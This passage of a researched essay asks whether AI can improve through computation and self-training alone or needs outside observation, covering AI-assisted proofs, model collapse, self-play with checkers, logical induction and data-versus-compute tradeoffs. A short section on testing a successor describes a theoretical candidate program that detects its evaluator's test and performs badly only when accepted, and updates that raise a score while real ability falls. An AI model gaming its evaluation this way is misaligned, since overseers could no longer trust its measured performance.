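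The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over this. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge for about a year on related equations. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 15 August, they had shown that a smooth force can cause infinite speeds in the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*.

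OpenAI then took the same general approach. Buckmaster says almost nobody else he knew was working on it, and he had uploaded all of the project's drafts to Codex. He says OpenAI first told him that it had simply given its model the problem, and that he learned only later that a whole team had been involved and had given the models easier problems first. He doesn't accuse the company of stealing his work and says he doesn't know whether it used his data (The Insider's *Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?*).

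OpenAI denies having looked at the pair's data while working on the proof, which it began on 1 September after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company can now see the pair's work and that the two approaches appear to be different. But Mills reports that OpenAI also said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

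If Buckmaster's drafts did influence the model, they may have been a hint that saved it a lot of searching. Even the rumour was useful information, because it suggested that such problems were within reach and so worth spending millions of dollars of computing on.

The dispute therefore matters more for how much the model did on its own than for whether the result required new observations. Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa, Buckmaster and Alpöge also got their ideas by doing mathematics, without measuring any fluid. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on flows with no outside force, claiming that the speed can still become infinite. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that had not been released when Hindustan Times reported on the paper.

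### Why games and proofs are favourable

These cases show that people already knew enough to derive a great deal that nobody had derived. The LessWrong commenter's first reserve, the inferences that an AI could draw but hasn't, was evidently large in mathematics. It may be smaller, or harder to use, in other fields.

The rules of games and mathematics are complete, so a program can work out the consequences of a move or an axiom without observing anything else. A computer can also score a finished game or verify the Jacobian map almost instantly, which lets a program make millions of mistakes without losing much time and provides a signal for training.

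Hindustan Times points out that Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem, much as someone had to give AlphaZero the right rules of chess.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). That is plausible for the parts of AI research that resemble a game with a score, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. It is less clear for improving a model's medical advice, because testing the advice may involve waiting to see what happens to patients.

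Physicists can easily check their mathematics, but not their theories. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure is weak evidence that new data are needed, since a better model might succeed with the same data. But if it produced several consistent theories that all fitted the existing measurements, only a new experiment could decide between them. The Navier–Stokes equations have a similar limit. They treat water as continuous, whereas real water consists of molecules and can't reach infinite speed. OpenAI's proof shows that the equations must stop describing water before its speed becomes infinite, but finding where would take other physical knowledge or a measurement.

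## Whether self-training needs a signal from outside

AlphaZero trained on its own games, but the rules determined who won. A language model can also train on its own text without any check on whether the text is good. Hector Zenil, who works on algorithmic information theory, argued in a 2026 paper that a model can't keep improving this way. He has since rewritten much of the paper and changed its title. In an earlier version, he claimed to prove that such training must make a model worse. In the latest version, he treats decline as one possible result, adds experiments, and argues mainly that self-improving systems have to test their proposals against "something they do not control".

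### Loss of diversity and random drift

Zenil's main quantity is α, the share of a model's training signal that comes from outside. In the simplest case, that signal is real data. If P is the distribution of the real data and Q is what the current model produces, the next model learns from the mixture

αP + (1 − α)Q.

A model that could copy this mixture perfectly would close a fraction α of its remaining gap to the real data in every round. With 10% real data, less than 1% of the original gap would remain after 44 rounds. With no real data, the gap would never change, because the model would only be copying itself.

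Real models learn from limited samples, and Zenil derives two ways they go wrong as α approaches zero. The first is a loss of diversity. Suppose a model uses 1,000 different words equally often and writes a 1,000-word text, from which the next model learns how often to use each word. Each word has about a 37% chance, (1 − 1/1000)^1000, of being missing from the text. If every model trains only on its predecessor's text, a missing word can never come back. About 630 words survive the first round, 160 are left after ten rounds and 20 after a hundred, and eventually every text repeats a single word.

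The second failure is random drift. Suppose heights in a population have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a model estimates the average from 100 people. Its estimate will typically be off by about one centimetre. The next model draws 100 heights from the first model rather than from real people, so it keeps that error and adds another. The errors are independent, so their total grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and after 100 rounds the estimate is typically off by about 10 centimetres. Including some real data in every round would pull the estimate back towards the true average.

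### Model collapse and how to avoid it

Researchers had seen such failures before Zenil's paper. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named them "model collapse" in 2023. Their 2024 article in *Nature* described language models that trained on their predecessors' output for several generations and eventually wrote nonsense.

Collapse is worst when each generation's output replaces the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) examines what happens when the output is added to the earlier data instead, and finds that models can then avoid collapse. The example of heights shows why. Each model now learns from the 100 real measurements and all the synthetic ones so far. In the second model's data, only half of the heights are new, so the new sampling error counts for half as much. In the third model's data, it counts for a third. Since the errors are independent, their squares add up, and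 the squared error relative to the first model's is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical error therefore stays below 1.3 centimetres, however many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) shows that the same constant turns up in many other statistical problems.

In this example, the share of real data also falls towards zero, from a half to a third to a quarter and so on. *Position* (2025) makes this point about accumulating data in general. So a falling α is not enough to cause collapse. Zenil's drift calculation also assumes that the synthetic data come only from the latest model, and that every round adds an error of the same size. The latest version of the paper acknowledges that no single formula covers all the findings on synthetic data.

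Other results are less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing in synthetic data generally harms a model unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. But it compares mixed data with the same amount of purely real data, so it shows a lasting disadvantage, not that models keep getting worse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can protect sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some others collapse anyway.

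### What counts as outside

Zenil defines an outside signal broadly, to include any signal whose truth or generating process doesn't depend on the model's current output. Examples are new measurements, the results of a fixed simulator, the score of a game and the verdict of a sound proof checker. The theorems about collapse therefore cover a model that copies its own output, but not a sealed computer that contains a proof checker. Zenil accepts that such a system can improve.

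A model can learn from training data it wrote entirely by itself if a checker accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Suppose 1% of a model's proofs are correct, and a checker accepts every correct proof and one in a thousand of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 proofs, it accepts 1,000 correct ones and 99 wrong ones, so 91% of the accepted proofs are correct. If the checker accepted proofs at random, only 1% of the accepted ones would be correct, and the model would learn nothing from the selection.

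The checker's verdicts add almost nothing to Kolmogorov complexity, but they can still inform a learner with limited computation. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, finding out that a particular attempt succeeded gives 6.6 bits of information to a learner that couldn't have predicted it.

### Zenil's experiment

The latest version of Zenil's paper tests self-training on 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of bits. The learner knows the 11,250 rules that are possible and sees eight bits of the sequence. In each of 14 rounds, it chooses a rule that fits its evidence and then adds one more bit to that evidence. The three versions of the experiment differ in where this bit comes from:

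| Source of the new bits | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Hidden rules found |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own chosen rule | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| The true sequence, at random positions | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| The true sequence, at positions the learner chooses | 1.000 | 100% |

In the first version, accuracy barely changed and stayed little better than guessing, even though the learner was perfectly consistent with its own evidence throughout. This shows that such consistency is a poor sign of accuracy.

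The self-trained learner could hardly have done better, because identifying one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits. Eight bits would leave about 44 candidates if they split the rules evenly. In the version with chosen positions, the learner requested the bits on which its leading candidates disagreed most. It found the rule after five rounds on average, when it had 13 true bits.

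Zenil calls the source of the true bits a verifier, but besides checking answers it reveals new facts about the hidden sequence, which a proof checker does not do. The experiment is good evidence that a learner needs observations when its data fit many rules, but it provides little evidence about a sealed computer with a proof checker.

Another of Zenil's experiments shows what computing can do with fixed data. The learner saw only 16 bits, but it could search through longer and longer rules. At the largest search budget, it predicted the next 64 bits with 74.8% accuracy by averaging the predictions of all the rules that fitted the data. A small transformer trained on the same 16 bits reached 54.4%. The search had an advantage, because the transformer didn't have the list of possible rules.

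### Training on one's own best answers

A model can gain from self-training even without a checker. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how this is possible when the data-processing inequality prevents self-training from creating information. They suggest that a model contains knowledge it can't use quickly. Models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one.

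In the simplest case, the model scores an answer by the probability it gives to the whole answer. Suppose it begins with "yes" 60% of the time and then gives one of ten equally likely explanations. The other 40% of the time, it begins with "no", and in 90% of those cases it gives the same explanation. If the model always picks the most likely next step, it begins with "yes" and produces an answer with a probability of 6%, although the most likely complete answer begins with "no" and has a probability of 36%. The model can easily calculate the probability of any answer, but finding the most likely one may take a long search and is NP-hard in the worst case.

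Training lets the model do this search in advance. For each practice question, the model writes several answers and keeps the one it assigns the highest probability. It then trains on the answers it kept, which makes it more likely to give such answers on the first attempt. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. They tested the search with seven models on six tasks, and choosing the most probable of 50 answers often gave better results than picking the most likely next step each time. When they trained some of the models on the selected answers, those models also improved.

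This form of training works only if the model already has a reasonable chance of producing a good answer. If a good answer turns up once in a million attempts, a sample of 50 will almost never contain one. Huang and colleagues prove that a version of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can overcome this limit.

Sharpening also assumes that a model's most probable answers tend to be right. One simple form squares the probabilities and rescales them so that they add up to one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. Squaring once raises this to 69%, and squaring three times raises it to 96%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, squaring once lowers this to 31%, and squaring three times lowers it to 4%. Telling these two cases apart requires a signal from outside the model.

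He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found both effects in practice. They studied training in which the reward comes from the model itself, such as its confidence or a majority vote among its answers. All the methods of this kind that they analysed strengthen the model's initial preferences. Results consistently rose and then fell, and when they fell depended more on the model's initial knowledge than on the details of the method. Training on small sets of problems avoided the fall. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) links the fall to how training on one problem changes the model's answers to others.

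*G-Zero* (2026) is an apparent counterexample. It describes a model that improved on open-ended tasks without a verifier, using its own measure of how hard a question is and how much a hint helps. The paper concludes that models can improve with internal feedback alone. But the sharpening account also predicts improvement, at least at first, so the result doesn't settle whether it can continue. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), the gains from a model's own feedback level off below those from correct labels, and prolonged training on majority votes ends in a sudden collapse.

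### Self-made tasks with a checker

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a checker but no tasks, so the model had to invent programming tasks and then solve them. In each task, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The checker runs the programs in Python to determine whether the answers are right.

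The model gets one point for a correct solution. For inventing a task, it gets 1 minus its average success rate on that task, or nothing if it always succeeds or always fails. Inventing a task that it solves in one of eight attempts is worth 0.875 points, so the scoring favors tasks that are hard but possible.

*SPADE* (2026) notes that training began from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Two models with seven billion parameters practised only on code, yet their average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. "Zero data" in the paper's full title refers to this stage of training. The models had already learned from a large amount of human text and code, so the practice may partly have made existing knowledge easier to use. Larger models gained more. In one family of coding models, the model with three billion parameters gained 5.7 points and the one with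 fourteen billion gained 13.2.

Later systems differ in where they get correct answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists several, including Agent0, which relies on a majority vote, and SPICE, which takes questions and answers from documents. The votes are the model's own answers, so voting can reinforce a mistake the model often makes. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses a formal verifier, which accepts a program only with a proof that it meets its specification, a stricter test than running the program on a few examples.

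Even a perfect checker doesn't ensure that the tasks are worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model invents theorems and tries to prove them, and Lean checks the proofs. Without further guidance, the model began inventing degenerate problems that didn't help it prove the theorems it was meant to learn. The paper therefore has the model also judge the quality of its problems, so training uses an internal signal as well as an outside one. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are connected to one another well enough. They also propose a measure of diversity to discourage needlessly complicated theorems.

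### Training without any human text

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used no human text in training. They started with two small networks with random parameters. One writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the other learns to predict their output byte by byte.

If the first network were rewarded for output that is hard to predict, it could write programs that print random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program if learning from its output would change the second network in a similar direction to that network's recent learning. Random bytes push the second network in no consistent direction, and output it already predicts well hardly changes it.

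The second network became better at predicting real text, images, speech and music, though it had trained on none of them. Its errors fell steadily as computing increased. Progress was much slower with training on randomly chosen programs, with short ones favoured as in the Solomonoff predictor. The first network found a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas choosing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average.

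These networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Cowsik and colleagues also used real text and DNA to choose some of the training settings, so a little information about the world influenced the training. They attribute the improvement to general patterns, such as copying and nesting, that occur in many kinds of data. They accept that facts about a particular world have to come from that world, so no amount of this training would teach a network the capital of France.

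The result also shows why the word "synthetic" can mislead. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, which may be true of models that copy other models' output. Cowsik and colleagues also trained their networks only on synthetic data, but a computer generated theirs by following fixed rules, and under Zenil's definition such data counts as an outside signal.

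### What a teacher supplies

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) is about when a learner can safely do without its teacher. In one example, a hidden rule labels every whole number 0 or 1. The rule adds up some of the number's last three binary digits and labels the number 1 if the sum is odd. There are eight ways to choose which digits to add, so identifying the rule takes three bits.

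Suppose the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. The third answer gives the learner no new information, because under all eight rules the label of 6 follows from the labels of 3 and 5. Two rules still fit, and they disagree about the number 1. If the learner had asked about 1 instead of 6, only one rule would have been left, and the learner could have labelled every number correctly without asking the teacher again.

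The teacher supplies three bits in this example, but the learner also has to know that the hidden rule is one of the eight. If any rule were possible, no finite number of answers would be enough. Lu proves that no program can always work out, from the code for a set of possible rules, which questions are sufficient to tell them apart, because such a program would solve the halting problem. For a particular set of rules, as in the example, it can be easy to prove that the questions are sufficient.

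A learner may still need its teacher after its predictions have stopped changing. In one of Lu's tests, some learners stopped using the teacher at that point, and in 193 of 600 trials their error rate was still above the permitted 2%.

Lu's account also clarifies that an instrument helps select among possible programs without adding to them. Each of the eight rules is a short program that a sealed computer could easily write, and the teacher only identifies the right one. Likewise, for the hidden coin, one trivial program prints "heads" and another prints "tails", and an observer with a camera can tell which is correct.

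### Testing a successor

A self-improving AI also has to decide whether a modified version of itself is better. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else, if the programs being tested may run for any length of time. As with the halting problem, one can write a candidate that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Letting the test make random choices doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate.

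This construction fails if the test gives each candidate a time limit, because the candidate can't finish running the test within its own limit. An exhaustive test of a limited number of candidates is reliable in that case, but only for performance within the time limit. Moser and colleagues describe how relying on such a test can go wrong over many updates. Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it solve one task quickly but lose the ability to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from ten to five. Occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

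The theorem concerns the worst case, and most proposed improvements don't contain a copy of the test. It applies equally to an automatic test that runs on someone else's computer, so it isn't an argument for observation in particular. Moser and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover a test that consults a human, but that doesn't show that the human would judge any better.

### Where to draw the boundary

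Much of the dispute about self-training depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system is only the neural network, then Python, Lean and the rules of chess are outside it, and Absolute Zero and AlphaZero receive an outside signal in every round. Their success is then consistent with Zenil's claim that lasting improvement requires such a signal. Silver and Sutton use this definition of the system when they count attempts to satisfy a proof checker as experience.

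If we draw the boundary around the whole computer, the checkers are inside it, and the same systems improved themselves without observing anything, which Troynikov's argument would rule out. This is the relevant boundary for a sealed program. A sealed computer can compute a proof checker's verdict from the proof and the checker's code, but it can't compute tomorrow's thermometer reading this way.

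It is harder to say whether a simulator counts as an outside signal. A computer with no outside input can run a weather simulator, and a model may learn to predict the simulator's output perfectly, but only measurements of the weather can show how well the simulator predicts it.

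## Whether thinking and observing can be kept apart

A sealed program can work out a digit of pi but not tomorrow's temperature, which suggests a clear distinction between thinking and observing. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program may still be unsure of its output. If the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, they have to look at the coin, but if the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, they can find the answer by calculation alone.

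Thinking and observing are easiest to separate for an ideal reasoner, whose beliefs follow the laws of probability exactly, because it can learn only by observing. One of those laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In standard logic, every statement implies a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Seeing the digit gives it log(1/1) = 0 bits of information, while seeing how a fair coin landed gives it log(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

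### The scandal of deduction

Real reasoners learn from deduction. Most people see at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to stop and count if the row has fifteen or twenty ones. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka spoke of a "scandal of deduction", because the standard theory of information couldn't explain what anyone gains from a proof. In that theory, the premises of a valid argument already contain all the information in its conclusion.

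Hintikka answered with a new measure, surface information, which D'Agostino and Larese (2023) trace to the 1960s and 1970s. Roughly, it counts every description of the world as possible unless the description obviously contradicts itself. Deduction then rules out descriptions by uncovering hidden contradictions in them, much as an observation rules out descriptions. Sequoiah-Grayson (2008), in *The Scandal of Deduction*, finds this measure useless for calculating how much we learn from a deduction, but agrees with Hintikka that the standard theory fails.

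Hintikka also thought that the only deductions that add information are certain arguments about relations, in which the reasoner has to introduce new individuals. An argument about ancestry, for example, may have to bring in someone's mother and then her mother. His view excludes propositional logic, which only combines whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". But propositional arguments can be very hard too. A program can test one by trying every combination of true and false, but 100 statements have 2^100 combinations, and probably no fast method works in every case. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, argue that this difficulty clashes with the idea that the premises already give us the conclusion.

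D'Agostino and Floridi attribute the difficulty of deduction to what they call virtual information, the assumptions that a reasoner makes temporarily. Suppose a guest left by the front door or the back door, and either way passed the dog. To conclude that the guest passed the dog, one first supposes that the guest used the front door, then the back door. The premises contain neither supposition. One such step creates two cases, but 20 nested steps can create 2^20, about a million. They propose a series of logics that allow progressively deeper nesting, each of which a computer can decide in polynomial time. A conclusion is then informative to anyone who can't nest suppositions deeply enough to reach it. A later paper, *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013), treats the ideal reasoner as a limit that real ones approach as their computing power grows.

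In a 1977 paper partly about computer chess, the statistician I. J. Good discussed "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thinking alone. Chess is a natural example because the players can see the whole board. A program might give White a 60% chance of winning, then search further and find a forced checkmate for White. Its estimate rises to 100%, although it has observed nothing new about the game.

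### A market in unproved statements

Good's idea raises the question of which probabilities are reasonable before anyone has a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues answer it with an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. The reasoner sets new prices every day and must accept all trades at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process, such as a community of mathematicians, keeps publishing theorems.

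Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then and gains another 50 cents every day after that. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit but its possible gains don't. The logical induction criterion is that no trader with a fast strategy can exploit the market, where a strategy is fast if it computes the trades for day n in time polynomial in n.

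A trader can exploit the prices of statements that nobody proves. Suppose mathematicians prove that at least one of two statements is true but never find out which, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. Prices that meet the criterion therefore have to be consistent with the logical connections between statements, not just with published theorems.

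The reasoner's prices also have to rise before the proofs are found. If a fast method can pick out a series of statements that are all provable, a trader could use it to buy them at low prices, so the reasoner must learn to price such statements high early. If no fast method can predict the distant digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" has to settle near 10 cents, since otherwise a trader could profit from the difference.

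Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. Each day it combines the strategies of a growing number of traders and looks for prices at which the combination makes no profitable trade. One obstacle is a statement such as "The price of this statement is below 50 cents." If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable, so the definition requires them to adjust their orders gradually as the price changes.

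The program is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. But it shows that a reasoner can learn by thinking in a principled way, with probabilities that improve as it receives more theorems. Those theorems come from a separate process, much as news reaches a stock market from outside, so the line between thinking and observing seems less clear.

### Computer proofs as evidence

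Philosophers had already argued about this over the four colour theorem. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof used a computer to check more than a thousand cases, far too many to work through by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians know the theorem partly by experiment, because they haven't followed the whole proof themselves and rely on evidence that a physical machine worked properly.

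Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that knowledge from a computer proof can still be independent of experience. People need eyesight to read the output, just as a student needs it to read a proof in a book, but that doesn't make eyesight part of the justification for the theorem.

Tymoczko's argument is hard to limit to computers. If a mathematician has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is about 37%. Anyone who trusts a long proof therefore relies on notes, memory and colleagues, all of which are physical and can fail. Yudkowsky makes a broader claim in *Complexity and Intelligence*, that every mathematical belief goes back to an observed event.

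Bayes' rule applies to a calculator as it does to any other instrument. Suppose someone gives each possible value of a digit of pi a probability of 10%. If a program that is wrong once in a thousand runs, with all wrong digits equally likely, prints a 7, the probability that the digit is 7 rises to 99.9%. If a second program with the same error rate and independent errors also prints a 7, the odds rise to about nine million to one. A second thermometer would confirm a temperature in the same way.

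So Yudkowsky is right that learning from a computation involves an observed event. But we can still separate thinking from observing by what the correct answer depends on. The digit, unlike a thermometer reading, follows from what a sealed program already has. This distinction works for real reasoners as well as ideal ones, but it doesn't tell us how much a program can achieve with few observations and a lot of computing, or with many observations and little computing.

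### A rule that takes data or computing to find

Suppose a hidden rule labels strings of 1,000 random bits. It adds up the bits at ten fixed positions and labels the string 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if even. A learner knows that the rule has this form but not which ten positions it uses. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten positions, so identifying the right set takes about 78 bits of information.

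A wrong choice of positions predicts each label correctly half the time, so each new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. The expected number of wrong choices left is about 0.2 after 80 examples and about two in ten million after 100. A hundred examples are therefore almost certainly enough to identify the right choice, but a learner that tries every choice at a billion a second needs about eight million years to find it.

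With more examples, the learner can use algebra instead. It gives each position an unknown that is 1 if the rule uses the position and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then an equation that specifies whether the sum of the unknowns at the string's 1s is odd or even. About 1,020 random examples nearly always determine all 1,000 unknowns, and the usual method, eliminating one unknown at a time, takes about 10^9 steps, or one second. The algebra needs so many more examples because it doesn't use the fact that only ten positions matter.

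One faster search lists all sets of five positions, about 8 × 10^12, and works out the labels each set would give the 100 examples. It then sorts the list and looks for two sets whose labels combine to give the real ones.

| Method | Examples | Steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every set of ten | 100 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 8 million years |
| Match two sets of five | 100 | about 10^13 | a few hours |
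| Solve the equations | 1,020 | about 10^9 | one second |

Ten times as much data can save a learner either eight million years of computing or a few hours, depending on which search method it would otherwise use. The matching method also needs over 100 terabytes of memory. A sealed program can't collect more examples, but it may be able to find a better search method.

The algebra depends on every label being correct. Elimination adds examples together, and if 1% of the labels are wrong, the label of a sum of 100 examples is wrong 43% of the time.

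### Training longer on the same text

Developers of language models face a similar choice. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the computing used for training grows fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by 3%. The simplest way to use more computing on the same text is to train on it repeatedly. According to earlier results summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes are nearly as good as new text. But Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* that small models predicted new text best after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then got worse, even as they kept improving on their training text.

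Averaging the predictions of several models helps. The models start from different random parameters, so some of their errors differ and partly cancel. In the theoretical model that Yang and colleagues analyse, the average of E models has a squared error of

shared error + (single model's error − shared error)/E.

If a single model's error is 10, and 6 of that is shared by all the models, four models together have an error of 7, and adding more models never brings it below 6. The shared part includes mistakes that all the models make because they learned from the same data. Even with the best training time and number of models, more computing only brings the error closer to a floor. Halving the remaining distance to that floor takes 2 to 16 times as much computing, depending on the data, and lowering the floor takes more data.

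Kim and colleagues measured how far extra computing can substitute for more text. They trained on 200 million tokens and found that large models needed up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorising. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, with their predictions averaged, then did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that infinitely many, infinitely large models would raise this factor to 5.17. A small model trained partly on text written by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so most of the extra computing is needed only during training.

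They report a larger factor, 17.5, for further training of an existing model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens had a higher average score than one trained in the usual way on 73 billion. But part of the improvement came from better training settings. With 4 billion tokens, the usual training gave an average score of 30.6%, and updating the model after smaller batches of text raised it to 34.5%. Repeated passes over the text and the use of eight models raised it to 40.6%.

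The gains shrink as computing increases. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) borrows Solomonoff's idea of averaging many explanations. Its method saves a series of models during training, teaches each one partly from its predecessor and combines their predictions. With a total of 256 passes over 100 million tokens, this did as well as a baseline method would with about 12 times as much text, and 960 passes raised that factor only to 12.9. Not all of the gain is due to computing, because the weights for combining the models came from a small amount of additional text.

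More computing can even make results worse if developers use it badly. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, tested an earlier recipe for choosing the size of a model and the number of passes through the text. With 100 million tokens, the recipe's results were best at about 10^19 operations and then got worse. When they adjusted the settings and averaged several models, the results kept improving up to 10^20 operations, the most they tested. By their rule of thumb, training a second model becomes worthwhile at about 2 × 10^19 operations for this amount of text. For ten times as much text, the threshold is about 80 times higher, so averaging mostly helps when text is very scarce relative to computing.

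None of these experiments shows how much a perfect learner could learn from the text. Kim and colleagues estimated the lowest loss each method could reach with unlimited computing, in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It was 3.43 for a single model of any size, 3.27 for any number of models with 300 million parameters, and 3.17 if both the size and the number could grow. All three used the same text, so at least the first two figures are limits of the method rather than of the data. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) lowered the limit for ensembles by at least a further 0.12 with synthetic text. But synthetic text can add outside knowledge if the model that writes it has learned from other data.

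### A world with limited computing power

Assumptions about the world can also reduce the number of observations a learner needs. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the world has limited computing power. In each round, the learner sees an input, predicts whether its label is yes or no, and then sees the correct label. A fixed rule determines the labels, and the learner knows what kind of rule it is. For example, the inputs might be numbers between 0 and 1, labeled yes if they are above a hidden threshold.

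If the numbers arrive independently at random, the threshold is easy to learn, because soon almost every new number is above a known yes or below a known no. But suppose each new number lies halfway between the highest known no and the lowest known yes. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere, the learner can only guess and is wrong half the time, however many rounds it plays.

To produce such a sequence, the world needs one more binary digit of the threshold in every round. A short program can't contain a million random digits. Voitovych and colleagues use this kind of limit to prove that a single algorithm can learn in every world whose inputs come from a program with a known time limit. The program may use random numbers, and successive inputs may depend on each other in any way. Over T rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

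d log T + d × 2^K × K²,

where K is the length of the shortest program that generates the inputs within the time limit. The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how varied the possible rules are. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination, which is 1 for thresholds. The second term doesn't depend on T, so the share of wrong predictions eventually falls towards zero.

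The algorithm does much of its computation before it observes any inputs. It runs a simulator that mixes the outputs of all programs within the time limit and favours short ones, much as the Solomonoff predictor does. This produces examples of inputs that the world might generate. The algorithm works out every way the possible rules could label these examples and constructs a candidate rule from each labelling. When the real inputs arrive, it picks candidates at random according to their weights and reduces the weight of every candidate that gets a label wrong. Voitovych and colleagues compare the method to Levin's universal search, because it works without being told which program generates the inputs.

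For a world with a 100-bit program, 2^K × K² is about 10^34, so the guarantee is useless in practice. If the learner's computing time can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, the bound on mistakes drops to about d log T + dK, or roughly 100 plus log T for thresholds, ignoring constants. So here, too, a learner can make up for missing observations with more computing. Pseudorandom generators help explain the gap between the two bounds. If they exist, the world can produce millions of digits of the threshold from a short key, and only a learner that computes for a long time can find that key.

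The theorem assumes that the labels don't react to the learner's predictions, which excludes the opponent in matching pennies who copies the learner's program. It also assumes that the true rule is of the kind the learner expects. Otherwise, no learner with only this sort of simulator has a useful guarantee, even for thresholds. An ordinary computer must also be able to simulate the world in reasonable time, which may not be possible for some quantum processes. The simulator produces only inputs, so the learner still has to get every label from the world.

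### Where the exchange stops

No amount of computing can make up for too few observations. In the example of the ten hidden positions, each label gives at most one bit, and the learner needs about 78 bits. After 40 examples, about 240 billion choices of positions still fit. A learner with unlimited computing power can list them all but has no reason to prefer one.

A large number of examples may not be enough either. Suppose the 500th and 501st bits happen to be equal in every recorded string, and the rule uses one of them. The labels would be the same whichever one it uses, so the learner can find the other nine positions but can't tell which of these two is the tenth, just as no number of passive records could show which of the two genes controls the other. The missing information is exactly one bit, and a single new example in which the two bits differ would supply it.
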